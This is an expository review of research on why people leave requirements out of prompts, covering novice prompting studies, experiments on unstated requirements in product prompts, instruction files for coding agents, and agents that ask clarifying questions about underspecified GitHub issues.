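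People can leave things out of a prompt for reasons other than the curse of knowledge. They may have forgotten a requirement or relied on a default, and some expect too much of a chatbot because they treat it like a person. Researchers could test for the curse directly by adapting the picture experiment. They would tell half the participants the shop's local facts, show everyone the same prompt, and ask how often a model working only from that prompt would book the right day. They could then run the model a few hundred times to measure the actual rate. If the participants who knew the facts overestimated the model's success more than the others did, the curse would also apply to how people judge machine readers.

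In the meantime, the findings on missing evidence suggest giving the prompt to a model in a fresh conversation, with none of the earlier discussion, and trying it on real requests from past customers. Past requests are better than invented ones because a manager who thought to invent a test about electric bicycles would probably have mentioned Thursdays already. Feedback did not make the Chicago students better at predicting what others thought, but a prompt writer doesn't need to get better at predicting the model, because a manager who sees the Tuesday booking can easily add the mechanic's hours.

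## Novices writing prompts for a chatbot and for code

The bicycle shop's manager can add the mechanic's hours after a booking goes wrong, but only if somebody tries a request that exposes the gap and then works out what is missing. In two early studies, people new to prompting often failed to do either. Participants in one study wrote instructions for a chatbot, and those in the other described short programs for a model to write. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so the failure rates are out of date, but the models caused only some of the failures.

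### A chatbot that teaches cooking

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave ten people without expertise in AI a tool called BotDesigner. Its chatbot ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model released before ChatGPT, and was supposed to talk a user through a recipe as a professional chef would. Participants changed the bot's behaviour by writing instructions in ordinary language, and they could use the tool to check a new prompt against several conversations.

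Most of the novices worked haphazardly. They chatted with the bot until something bothered them, added an instruction about it, and looked at the next reply. If the reply was better, they considered the problem solved. If it wasn't, they tended to conclude that the model couldn't do what they wanted. One conversation can't support either conclusion. Suppose the bot explains unfamiliar cooking terms in half of all conversations even without being told to. An instruction that does nothing will appear to work half the time, and one that helps a little will often appear to fail.

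Participants also expected the bot to take instructions as a person would. Someone asking a colleague for help says what they want and leaves the details to the colleague, without dictating sample lines. Participants likewise told the bot what to do and rarely gave it examples, although examples are a good way to steer a model like GPT-3. An example can also seem too narrow to help, since a sample reply about chopping onions doesn't obviously teach a bot how to talk about boiling pasta.

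With only ten participants, the study can't show how common these habits are, and the researchers did not count missing requirements. The study is more useful for explaining why testing can fail to reveal an omission. For example, a developer who tests a travel adviser only on domestic trips may not notice that its prompt leaves out visas.

In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue that the difficulty starts before the person has typed anything. Without menus and buttons to show what a program can do, people facing an empty text box have to imagine it. The "gulf of envisioning" is the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that would get a good result. The paper's example is someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor". They may not have thought through what writing a toast involves, and therefore what they need to decide (the capability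 gap). They may not know how to tell the model what they want (the instruction gap). They may also have no clear picture of a good toast to compare the result with (the intentionality gap). A fuller prompt would specify that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring and that the toast should last about five minutes, with some humour and good wishes for the golf course. The paper bases its argument on theories from cognitive science and does not measure the size of any of the gaps.

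### Describing a function to a code model

Programming tasks make it easier to see what a prompt lacks, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. StudentEval, a dataset that Babe and colleagues published in 2024, contains 1,749 prompts by 80 American students who had taken exactly one programming course. Each student worked on eight tasks from a set of 48, as follows:

1. The student sees the name and inputs of a Python function, with three to five test cases that show what it should return.
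2. The student describes the function in ordinary language.
3. An OpenAI code model, code-davinci-002, writes the function from its name, its inputs and the description. The model does not see the test cases.
4. The platform runs the code on the test cases. If any of them fails, the student can revise the description or give up.

The students could therefore see information that the model wasn't given. The curse of knowledge might do harm in that situation, but the experiment did not test for it.

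Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, observed 120 beginning programmers and found that they struggled to write and edit prompts. The students often blamed their wording. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, used the StudentEval prompts to test whether the problem was the wording or that the students had left out information the model needed.

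Experienced programming teachers listed the clues for each of 33 tasks. A clue is one piece of information about what the function should do, and most tasks had between three and eight. The teachers found the clues by reading successful prompts and prompts by experts. They then went through 303 sequences of attempts, each by one student on one task. They marked which clues the first prompt contained and whether each later edit added a clue, deleted one, changed how fully the prompt described one, or left the information as it was. The researchers also grouped the attempts by what the generated code did on the tests, so they could see when a student had rewritten a prompt and got a wrong result that the student had already seen.

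One task, total_bill, is to calculate the cost of a shopping list including tax. In one test case, the list has six eggs at 0.99 each, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves of bread at 3.50 each, and the tax rate is 7%. The items come to 14.43, or 15.4401 with tax, but the expected output is 15.44. The function therefore has to round its answer, which the student can infer only from the two decimal places in the expected output. One student described the multiplication and the tax correctly, saw the test fail, added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places, and passed.

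Another student, S23, never mentioned rounding. S23's first prompt contained most of the eight clues. When it failed, S23 made a trivial change. The third prompt described the list's structure in more detail, although the earlier description had been clear enough, and the new code gave a wrong result that S23 had already seen. The fourth prompt added a missing clue about the calculation and dropped another that the model didn't need. Many other students who reached this point then passed by adding the clue about rounding, but S23 gave up.

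Across all tasks, students succeeded 86% of the time when their last prompt contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. The paper's introduction describes prompts with missing clues as almost always failing, which doesn't fit a 40% success rate. Some prompts succeeded despite missing clues because the function's name gave a clue away or because the student listed the expected answers, which satisfied the tests without describing a rule.

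S23's return to an earlier wrong result was typical of students who got stuck. Sequences with such a loop ended in success 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. In 90% of the edits inside loops, the prompt was missing a clue, yet three quarters of the edits only reworked existing clues. Of the 44 sequences that escaped from a loop, 13 escaped when the student added a clue, 20 when the student described an existing clue more fully, and only seven through a trivial edit. Hard tasks probably produce both more loops and more failures, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a missing clue.

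### Changing the words and keeping the information

To test the students' own explanation, Lucchetti and colleagues marked every reference to 12 programming concepts in 953 of the prompts. They then changed only the terms for one concept at a time, replacing them with other terms that students use, such as "whole numbers" for "integers". A smaller and a larger version of Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote 200 programs for each prompt before and after the change.

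Putting in the standard term rarely rescued a failing prompt, which suggests that vocabulary was not what held the students back. Some wrong terms did make prompts worse. Replacing "return" with "print" lowered the success rate because a function that prints its answer only shows it on the screen instead of passing it back to the rest of the program. Calling a list a "set" also did harm, since a set is a different kind of data in Python.

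Replacing individual terms can't fix a sentence that is ambiguous as a whole. In one task, a student wanted to add up the masses of the planets in a table that also contained other entries, and wrote "If the key is a planet". The table was called planets, so the model's code checked whether each entry was in the table, which was always true. That prompt contained every clue and still failed, but such cases were uncommon.

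The paper's evidence about wording is stronger than its evidence about clues, because the researchers changed the wording experimentally but only observed which clues were present. They also took the clues partly from prompts that had worked, which makes it less surprising that prompts with all the clues tended to work. Adding only the missing clue to failing prompts would have been more comparable to the wording test. Still, the wording result alone suggests that a tool offering better technical terms would do little for these students.

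People with more training also tended to patch their prompts. *Interactions with Prompt Problems* (Prather, Denny and colleagues, 2024) reports an exploratory study from March 2023 in which 36 computer science graduate students were shown a programming problem as a picture and asked to get ChatGPT to solve it. Fifteen of them shared their chat logs. Many first prompts were too vague to solve the problem, and students then tended to add explanations in further messages instead of restructuring the original prompt. When the code produced errors, they asked ChatGPT to fix them without looking for the cause. That can work in a one-off chat, but in a product, a correction typed into one conversation doesn't reach the next user. The researchers later built Promptly, a tool that sets such problems as exercises so that beginners can practise prompting.

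### Training people to look for requirements

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, tried to teach novices to state requirements more completely. They randomly assigned 30 people with little or no background in language technology to two kinds of training, 15 to each. Before and after the training, each participant wrote prompts to reproduce two existing programs, a game (tic-tac-toe or Connect Four) and a chat assistant that either gave travel advice or helped people outline their writing. Participants had to work out the requirements by playing the game and reading the assistant's past conversations.

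The researchers had a list of requirements for each program, including some that a model would be unlikely to guess, such as crossing out the winning cells in Connect Four. A participant's score was the average of the percentage of requirements the prompt stated correctly and the percentage of wanted features that appeared when GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, followed the prompt.

The requirement group spent 40 minutes practising on Tetris and an email proofreader. They told a chatbot tutor what each program should do, and the tutor compared their description with the researchers' list. If someone forgot the title above the Tetris board, the tutor might ask what was on top of the board. When a participant stated a requirement correctly, an expert's version of it appeared in a document beside the chat. A vague description of the game could produce a deliberately faulty version. For example,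 a participant who wrote only that keys should move the pieces might get a Tetris in which pieces could move up.

The control group watched a 20-minute video on prompting, which recommended clear instructions, examples and a stated format. They then practised on the same two programs using ChatGPT.

The requirement group's average score rose from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the control group's rose by only 0.7 percentage points. Omissions in the requirement group fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per participant, but wrong or ambiguous requirements rose from 0.5 to 0.7. When participants tried their chat assistant prompts in ChatGPT at the end, eight of the 15 in the requirement group made meaningful changes to the requirements, compared with two in the control group. Most of the others in the control group changed only the wording or nothing at all, much like the students who got stuck in loops.

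This is good evidence that the training worked on the task it taught. But practice and test were very similar, since both asked people to infer requirements from a finished program. The tutor could ask about the missing title only because its list included the title. Somebody designing a new assistant has no finished version to study, and no tutor can have a complete list of what that person wants. Bond and colleagues' business students had trouble at that earlier stage, working out their own objectives. The test also came right after the training, so it can't show whether the skill lasts. Even the best participant's final score was only 63%.

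Ma and colleagues also tested whether software could supply the missing requirements, by running all the prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular tool that rewrites prompts to make them more effective. It added an average of half a missing requirement per participant. With its help, the control group gained 7.3 points, well short of the 19.1 points that the requirement group gained without it. Prompt Maker could add common features, such as a message when a game ends in a tie, but it never added the requirement to cross out the winning cells to any of the 51 prompts where it could have. It also sometimes introduced mistakes. When two participants described their game as "interactive", the tool turned this into a request for a web application, which the model built badly.

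### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Ma and colleagues also gave the same prompts to o3-mini, a later OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering, so the writers' omissions stayed fixed while the model changed. Its outputs scored 9.7 points higher than GPT-4o's. The benefit of training also grew, to 23 points for the requirement group against 2 for the control group. The correlation between how completely a prompt stated the requirements and how good the output was rose from 0.71 to 0.80. Some correlation is inevitable when closely related lists grade both the prompt and the output, but that applies to both models. The stronger model was better at doing what people asked, so those who stated more of what they wanted benefited more from it.

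Other results seem at first to show a much larger improvement. In workshops described in *Educating future engineers about LLMs* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026), 226 engineering students, mostly in pairs, wrote prompts for steering a robot around obstacles on a grid. On the simplest task, 18.7% of prompts produced a faultless route with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that doesn't reason before answering, compared with 55.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which does. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro was run on the hardest task, where 21.6% of prompts produced a faultless route.

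These figures are weak evidence about omissions. The students wrote a separate prompt for each model, and a system prompt already contained the map and the basic rules. Collisions were the most common fault even though those rules included one against hitting obstacles. On the hardest task, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 355 points out of 1,000 with the researchers' own plain description, and 650 with added advice on how to approach two of the checkpoints. That advice helps with planning, so a model that planned better wouldn't need it, even if it were no better at guessing what the writer wants.

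Recent studies suggest that inexperienced users still supply less information when they build whole applications by "vibe coding", which means asking a model for software and mostly ignoring the code. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) watched nine beginning and ten advanced students make a web application with Replit, a service that shows a working preview and hides the code by default. The advanced students' prompts were much more likely to contain relevant details about the application's features and existing code. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) compares self-reports from non-developers, novice programmers and professionals about their vibe coding. Non-developers were less likely than either other group to say they gave the model rich context, and more likely to report confusion or breakdowns in checking the results. Neither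 study shows how much of the missing context a strong model could have filled in correctly.

A better model has the least information to work from when a request depends on the user's taste. *Expanding the Generative AI Design Space through Structured Prompting and Multimodal Interfaces* (Karnatak, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with six small business owners in and around Manchester about advertising with AI. The owners had a strong sense of their brand but found it hard to put into a prompt. One asked for something funny, which the owner called "quite subjective", and had to edit the result heavily. In response, the researchers built a prototype that asks separately for brand values, audience, goals and pictures the owner likes. Its panels resemble the category names that Bond and colleagues gave their students, but also let an owner point to a picture instead of describing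 a style. The paper demonstrates the prototype with an invented travel agency, so it doesn't show whether real owners would state more of what they want.

On this evidence, stronger models reduce one part of the novices' problem, because they follow stated requirements more reliably and often supply the usual features unasked. A student working on total_bill today could also paste the test cases into the prompt, and a current model would very likely infer the rounding from them. Even without them, it might round because prices normally have two decimal places. An old model and a platform that did not give it the examples therefore contributed a good deal to S23's failure.

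The other part may become harder to see. Suppose the bill is for a shop that rounds cash payments to the nearest five cents, and the student forgets to say so. A model that rounds to the cent will produce a neat program that passes all three tests, so the student will have no reason to look further, whereas the 2023 model's mistake caused a failed test. Ma and colleagues expect this kind of omission to persist, because a model with a strong default may have no sign that anything is missing.

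None of these experiments measured whether people notice fewer of their own omissions when the output looks better, so that idea is still mostly untested. The newest models in the direct comparisons, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also far behind the best models of late 2026. Researchers could test the idea by rerunning Ma and colleagues' experiment with a current model and asking participants what the finished program still lacks before showing them the list of requirements. If these participants find fewer of the gaps than people who see GPT-4o's rougher programs, the stronger model's output is making omissions harder to notice.

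## Product prompts with requirements left out

A model's defaults can hide an omission, but they can also make stating a requirement unnecessary. Yang and colleagues, who gave the example of the travel adviser, measured how often models meet unstated requirements, how stable that behaviour is, and what happens when a developer states every requirement.

### A trip adviser and 60 requirements

Their travel prompt comes from a published custom version of ChatGPT. It asks for personalized recommendations based on budget and dates, and tells the model to ask about interests and diet but not to handle bookings. Three of its seven bullet points are about tone. It doesn't mention weather or visas, so someone who asks for a week in China in July could get a cheerful itinerary from Beijing to Shanghai and not learn about the visa requirement until they reach the airport.

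The other two tasks were writing product descriptions for an online shop and explaining code to a learner. For each task, the researchers gathered possible requirements in three ways:

1. GPT-4o extracted the requirements in existing prompts.
2. GPT-4o brainstormed ways in which an answer could fail.
3. GPT-4o read answers by three smaller models and suggested what they lacked.

The researchers removed duplicates and items that applied to only one example, and annotators picked the ones they considered important from the rest. This left 20 requirements per task. The travel list, for example, includes visas and weather.

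Developers may be more likely to leave out conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. Of the 21 requirements on the list that came from existing prompts, only three were conditional, compared with 21 of the other 39. Part of this difference comes from the brainstorming instructions, which asked GPT-4o for forgotten reminders and warnings, and these are usually conditional.

Each test prompt contained half of a task's requirements. If the 20 travel requirements are placed in a circle, each prompt takes ten neighbouring ones, starting one place after the previous prompt. The visa requirement appears in ten of the 20 prompts, so the researchers could compare the same model on the same requests with and without it.

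A validator then checked each answer against all 20 requirements. The validator was a short Python script for requirements like length, and a language model following a written plan for most others. A person reviewed 1,095 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them. A requirement's accuracy is the percentage of answers that meet it.

The validator counts a requirement as met when it doesn't apply to a request, which inflates accuracy scores on conditional requirements. Suppose 20 out of 100 travel requests are for trips abroad and the adviser never mentions visas. It still scores 80% on visas, although it failed every traveller who needed the reminder.

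### Requirements that models meet anyway

The researchers ran the prompts on GPT-4o, o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3. Leaving a requirement out lowered its accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by as much as 93.1. But in 41.1% of cases the models met the unstated requirement anyway, by which Yang and colleagues mean in more than 98% of answers. The rate depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

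| Kind of requirement | Met without being stated |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |
| Taken from existing prompts | 65.2% |
| From brainstorming | 40.0% |
| From errors in models' answers | 21.5% |

Models have learned general habits such as opening with a summary, but they are much worse at anticipating special cases. Their result for conditional requirements is especially poor given that the scoring rule favours such requirements. The figure for requirements found in models' errors means less, because the researchers looked for things that models fail to do.

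Yang and colleagues conclude from the 65.2% that developers are bad at judging what they need to state. The travel prompt, for example, has three bullet points on a tone that models adopt readily and none on visas. This looks like the poor resolution that Tullis and Feder found in people judging what others know. But some of these lines may date from an earlier model that needed them, and a developer may state a requirement to make sure it is still met after the next change.

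Such changes are risky. When a requirement was unstated, its accuracy varied over twice as much with the prompt's other requirements than when it was stated. For example, safety advice for solo travellers appeared or disappeared as the researchers changed the rest of the prompt.

Model updates had a similar effect. The researchers compared versions within each of two model families, three 2024 versions of GPT-4o and three generations of Llama 3. Most requirements stayed about the same or improved, but 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points in an update, almost twice the share for stated ones. GPT-4o's August version was 48% less likely than its May version to write product descriptions that were easy to skim. A shop that had never asked for skimmable descriptions, because the model had always written them, would have had no reason to check for this change.

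### How many answers a developer would have to read

Developers usually discover a missing requirement by reading answers until one bothers them. Yang and colleagues calculate how many answers that takes. Let p be the chance that a single answer reveals the problem:

p = (chance the requirement applies) × (chance the model violates it) × (chance the developer notices)

To find the problem with probability s, the developer has to read

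N = log(1 − s) ÷ log(1 − p)

answers. Suppose 20% of requests are for trips abroad, the adviser forgets visas on half of them, and the developer always notices. Then p is 0.1, and a 95% chance of finding the omission takes 29 answers. If the requirement applies to 5% of requests, the model violates it a fifth of the time and the developer notices half the violations, p falls to 0.005 and N rises to 598. The developer would have to repeat this after each change to the prompt or the model.

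Even this is optimistic for a requirement the developer has not thought of. The formula assumes that each answer gives the developer an independent chance to notice the missing requirement, but a developer who never thinks about visas will probably still overlook them in the six-hundredth itinerary. A list of possible requirements or a reader who knows about travel would help that developer more than another hundred answers.

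### The case for leaving things out

A developer can reasonably answer that no prompt contains everything and that models exist partly to fill the gaps. If a model already writes in English and opens with a summary, telling it to do so makes the prompt longer without changing the output. Longer prompts also cost more, since most providers charge for input text.

Yang and colleagues also found that models meet each requirement less reliably, on average, when a prompt contains more of them. When a prompt contained one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama 3.3's to 79.7%. Some requirements fell much further. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy on using analogies and examples in code explanations dropped by 81.3 percentage points.

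Some of this loss comes from conflicts between requirements. In about 11% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered accuracy on the other by more than five points. For instance, it is hard to explain code to somebody with minimal coding knowledge while also describing its error handling and software libraries. The code task also had a 500-word limit, within which the model had to meet up to 18 other requirements, and a human writer would struggle with that too. But the researchers also found large losses without any obvious conflict, which they attribute to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

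They call stating everything an "anti-pattern", but their figures don't show that leaving requirements out at random is better. They later added two tasks, health advice and lesson planning, and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With half the requirements in the prompt, accuracy was 83.6% for those stated and 59.5% for those left out, or about 72% for the whole list. With 19 of the 20 requirements stated, accuracy on those 19 was 78.5%. Even if accuracy on the unstated one was only 59.5%, the whole list would average about 78%. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures may not cover the same mix of models, but it suggests that a developer who doesn't know what the model does by default should state more requirements, even though accuracy on the stated ones falls.

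Omitting a requirement is therefore a good choice when the developer has checked that the model meets it anyway, and will check again when the model changes. Trusting a default without checking is much riskier for conditional requirements than for format requirements. It is also riskier where a failure would be serious, because an average across requirements gives a missed visa and a missed summary the same weight.

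All the models in these experiments are from 2024 or 2025 and are much less capable than those of late 2026. Stating a requirement has fewer drawbacks as models get better at following instructions, but it also becomes less necessary as they get better at guessing, so progress alone doesn't determine how much a prompt should contain. In the two added tasks, models met only 25.1% of unstated requirements, a lower share than in the original three, which shows how much the rate also depends on the task.

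### Letting a program choose what to state

Checking every default by hand is tedious, so Yang and colleagues built two prompt optimizers, programs that try versions of a prompt and keep the best. Both rely on the validators.

The first, COPRO-R, extends an existing optimizer called COPRO, which repeatedly asks a language model to rewrite the prompt. COPRO normally chooses between versions using a general grade from 1 to 10, while COPRO-R uses average accuracy on all the requirements, including any that the new version leaves out. The resulting prompts put requirements in a more logical order and merged related ones.

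The second optimizer keeps the wording and chooses which requirements to include. It represents each choice as a row of switches, r = (r₁, …, rₙ), where rᵢ is 1 if the prompt states requirement i and 0 if it doesn't. The program looks for

r* = arg max f(r)

which means the setting of the switches that gives the highest value of f, the average accuracy on the whole list. Suppose a travel prompt states three requirements and scores 98% on friendly tone, 84% on public transport and 82% on visas, for an average of 88%. Without the line about tone, the scores might be 97%, 92% and 93%, for an average of 94%. The program would leave tone out because the model is friendly anyway and does better on the other two.

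With 19 requirements there are 524,288 possible settings, far too many to test. The program uses Bayesian optimization, which learns from the settings it has already tried which others look promising, and it had a budget of only nine prompts. The researchers started from prompts with 19 requirements and ran them on Llama 3.3, with these results:

| Prompt | Code explanations | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
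|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| OpenAI's prompt optimizer | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |
| Bayesian | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |

COPRO-R raised scores by 5.8 points on average. The Bayesian optimizer raised them by 3.8 points and cut the prompts' length by nearly half. It was most likely to drop format requirements, which models tend to meet without being told. But the travel adviser gained less than one point from either method, which is small compared with the variation between prompts. Much of COPRO-R's advantage over COPRO may come from doing more grading. When the researchers gave both the same budget on the code task, COPRO came within 0.2 points of COPRO-R but took 2.8 times as long.

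The greater limitation is that somebody has to supply the list. If visas aren't on it, they have no effect on f, just as the flower bed had no effect on the parcel robot's reward. An average also lets the program sacrifice a rare but serious requirement to meet several trivial ones. A developer could give visas a larger weight in f, but would first have to decide how much they matter.

### Standing instructions for coding agents

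Developers who use coding agents put many of their requirements in standing files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects. About a quarter had such a file at the top level, with a median of 818 words of instructions. Of those projects, three quarters had rules about code conventions, nearly as many had rules about building the software, and about half told the agent to verify its work before declaring it finished. The topic figures are approximate because language models assigned the topics, and the human reviewer often disagreed with them.

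Unlike the travel prompt, these files often contain conditional instructions. More than half the projects tied a rule to a particular moment in the work, and a similar share stated an exception. Developers may write these conditions because they see the agent's mistakes in their own code and add a rule each time, whereas a travel company doesn't see what happens to its customer at the airport. Four out of five projects had edited their instructions after creating them.

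Some of the rules cover matters where no default could suit everyone. Of the projects with rules about commit messages, the short notes that accompany each code change, 7.5% forbade crediting an AI, while 59 projects required it. A model can't tell from general knowledge which rule a project follows. Yet 74% of all directives came without a reason, so the agent has little information for handling cases the rule's writer did not foresee.

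Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, looked for gaps in 238 SKILL.md files. A skill is a folder of instructions for one type of task, which an agent loads only when needed. They collected 26 recommendations from 29 online guides and counted each departure as a "smell", a programmers' term for a sign of poor quality. All but one of the files had at least one smell, and the average file had 10.5. Their detector, which relied mainly on a language model, found that 69% of files had no step for checking the result, 71% included no common caveats and 77% gave the agent no way to ask a human.

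As with the missing security instructions in AGENTS.md files, these departures from popular advice may not be omissions. The detector was also unreliable on some items. For example, it reported missing caveats in 71% of all files, while the researchers found them missing in 57% of the 53 they checked by hand. Hong and colleagues did not test whether agents did worse with files that had more smells. The more useful finding is that, in the 142 files that had changed at least once, smells seldom disappeared after they had entered a file.

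### Developers in Bangladesh

Files show what developers wrote, but not why they wrote it or what they decided to leave out. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, and watched 14 developers build a small web application with their own AI tools. They recruited largely through their own networks, so the participants were probably more comfortable with AI than most.

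In the survey, 60.3% of respondents said they usually or almost always planned a prompt before writing it. But 88.8% said they at least occasionally changed the wording without knowing what helped, much like the students who kept rewriting clues their prompts already contained.

The observed developers often moved their requirements out of the chat and into files, including plans the agent had to follow one phase at a time. One developer's team had started with separate instruction files for each member, then combined them into shared skills to keep everyone's code consistent. Writing the files still involved trial and error. One participant stopped mid-task to add a return type (the kind of data a function should give back) after realizing the file didn't specify it.

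Public skills did not solve this for one survey respondent, who got "wrong folder layout, unfamiliar component style, and inconsistent naming" from them. The respondent's own skills contained the team's folder structure and review standards, and reportedly made a colleague ten times faster, though nobody measured this. The complaint about public skills makes sense, because someone outside the team can't know its conventions.

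The developers also had a financial reason to leave things out. About two fifths of respondents paid for all or part of their AI use themselves. Providers charge by the token, a small unit of text, and the team with shared skills used ordinary code templates for some conventions because, one member said, "a template doesn't require any AI power, so no token use". Other participants kept some work away from the agent entirely. One set up each new project by hand because the agent sometimes chose outdated packages. A developer who does this can leave the right versions out of the prompt on purpose.

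Shared conventions also made the agent's code easier to navigate. When the researchers asked participants to explain or change part of what they had just built, two who had typed almost none of the code found their way around it as quickly as those who had written theirs by hand. A team skill had made the agent use a structure those two already knew.

In response, Latif and colleagues built Better Skills, a prototype that asks a developer about topics such as the framework, database and testing, then assembles a skill from fixed templates. Three of the participants gave informal feedback. They liked the step-by-step explanations, but two wanted the prototype to cover more patterns. The researchers did not test whether it produces more complete files or better code.

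### Whether the files improve results

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues ran four coding agents with and without instruction files. They used 300 established programming tasks and 138 new ones from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. An agent succeeded if its code passed a set of tests. Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, and agent-generated files lowered it slightly on both sets of tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

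The poor results for generated files are unsurprising. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes how an agent writes the first version by inspecting the project, usually after the developer types a command such as /init. The file can therefore include only what the agent could have found out anyway, not what the developer has in mind.

The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a package tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Following the files accounted for part of the extra cost, because agents with a file ran more tests and read more of the project.

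However, passing tests is a poor measure of whether these files serve their purpose. A project might want short functions, a certain commit format and no new dependencies, and code that ignores all three can still pass. The researchers had also used a model to rewrite each task description with precise specifications, because many of the originals were too vague to test. This made the scoring fairer but removed many of the gaps that a file might have filled. The experiment is good evidence that a general description of the project doesn't help agents solve well-specified problems, but much weaker evidence on whether writing down a team's preferences gets the team what it wants. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend keeping the files for specific conventions and other requirements that an agent can't find elsewhere.

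Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison with newer models on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 55.6% of runs with the project's file and 53.3% without it. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 56.9% with the file and 58.8% without it. With so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect, so the file may still have a useful effect. The near misses are more informative, because Khatri found that the agents had mostly made design or coding mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented.

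The instruction file for one of Khatri's projects warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per task, compared with 2.4 times with it, and took about 30% longer overall. This result covers only a handful of tasks and was not statistically significant, but the mechanism is plausible because the agent had no way of knowing at the start that this project's tests were slow.

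Following an instruction file can also do harm when the project has changed since the file was written, so somebody has to keep each added rule up to date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) addresses this problem.

Agents don't follow every rule, either. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared instructions from 621 versions of such files with 6,541 code changes that agents made in 268 projects. They had a language model write a small checking program for each instruction whose effects would be visible in the code. Agents complied more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never. Part of this split arises because about a quarter of the instructions had just one relevant code change, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%.

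Many instructions couldn't be checked this way. For example, "Run the linter" tells the agent to use a program that looks for style errors, but the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it. A developer who cares about that rule can set up the project to run the linter on every change and reject any that fail, which works whether or not the agent has read the file.

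## Incomplete coding tasks and models that ask questions

An instruction file contains only what somebody thought to write down. A coding agent could ask about missing details before it starts, but this helps only if the agent notices that something is missing, asks about the right thing, and reaches a person who knows the answer.

### GitHub issues with the details removed

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on 500 real GitHub issues, the reports people file when software has a bug or lacks a feature. The issues come from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark whose human reviewers kept only issues with enough detail to solve. For each issue, GPT-4o wrote a summary that described the general problem but left out what an agent would need to fix it. On average, about 18% of the words in the original issue also appeared in the summary.

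One summary mentioned a method that fails on a certain kind of input but did not name the method. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method, a simulated user answered "Header.fromstring".

Six models tried to fix the issues under three conditions:

1. *Full.* The agent receives the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and can't ask questions.
2. *Hidden.* The agent receives only the summary and can't ask questions.
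3. *Interaction.* The agent receives the summary and has to ask questions, in at most three exchanges. GPT-4o plays the person who reported the issue. It has the original text, the discussion and a list of the files to change, and replies "I don't have that information" if these don't contain the answer.

A fix counted as working if it passed the project's own tests. Every model did significantly better after asking questions than with the summary alone, but significantly worse than with the full issue. After asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

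These percentages are easy to misread because they include issues the model can solve without asking anything. Suppose a model solves 50 issues with full descriptions, 30 with summaries and 40 with summaries after asking questions. It reaches 80% of its full performance, but asking questions closes only half of the gap between summaries and full descriptions. At one point the paper describes its 80% figure as a share of that gap, which would be a much stronger result.

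In absolute terms, Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the issues after asking questions, and Haiku solved 26.8%. The paper gives 41.8% for Sonnet 4 in one place, but its breakdown by question type implies about 62%, so it is unclear how much better the newer model was.

Some of the help was also unrealistic. DeepSeek-v2 asked which files to change in 31% of cases, and solved 13.2% of those issues compared with 4.6% of the rest. Someone reporting a bug often wouldn't know which files to change, and a good agent can find them by searching the code.

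### Noticing that something is missing

In the Interaction condition, the prompt told agents that the user was holding back details. A second experiment gave each agent either the full issue or the summary and let it decide whether to ask questions. The neutral prompt told agents to ask if anything was unclear, while the strongest prompt told them their success depended on having all the details.

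| Model | Asked about summaries, neutral prompt | Asked about full issues, neutral prompt | Asked about summaries, strong prompt | Asked about full issues, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
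| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

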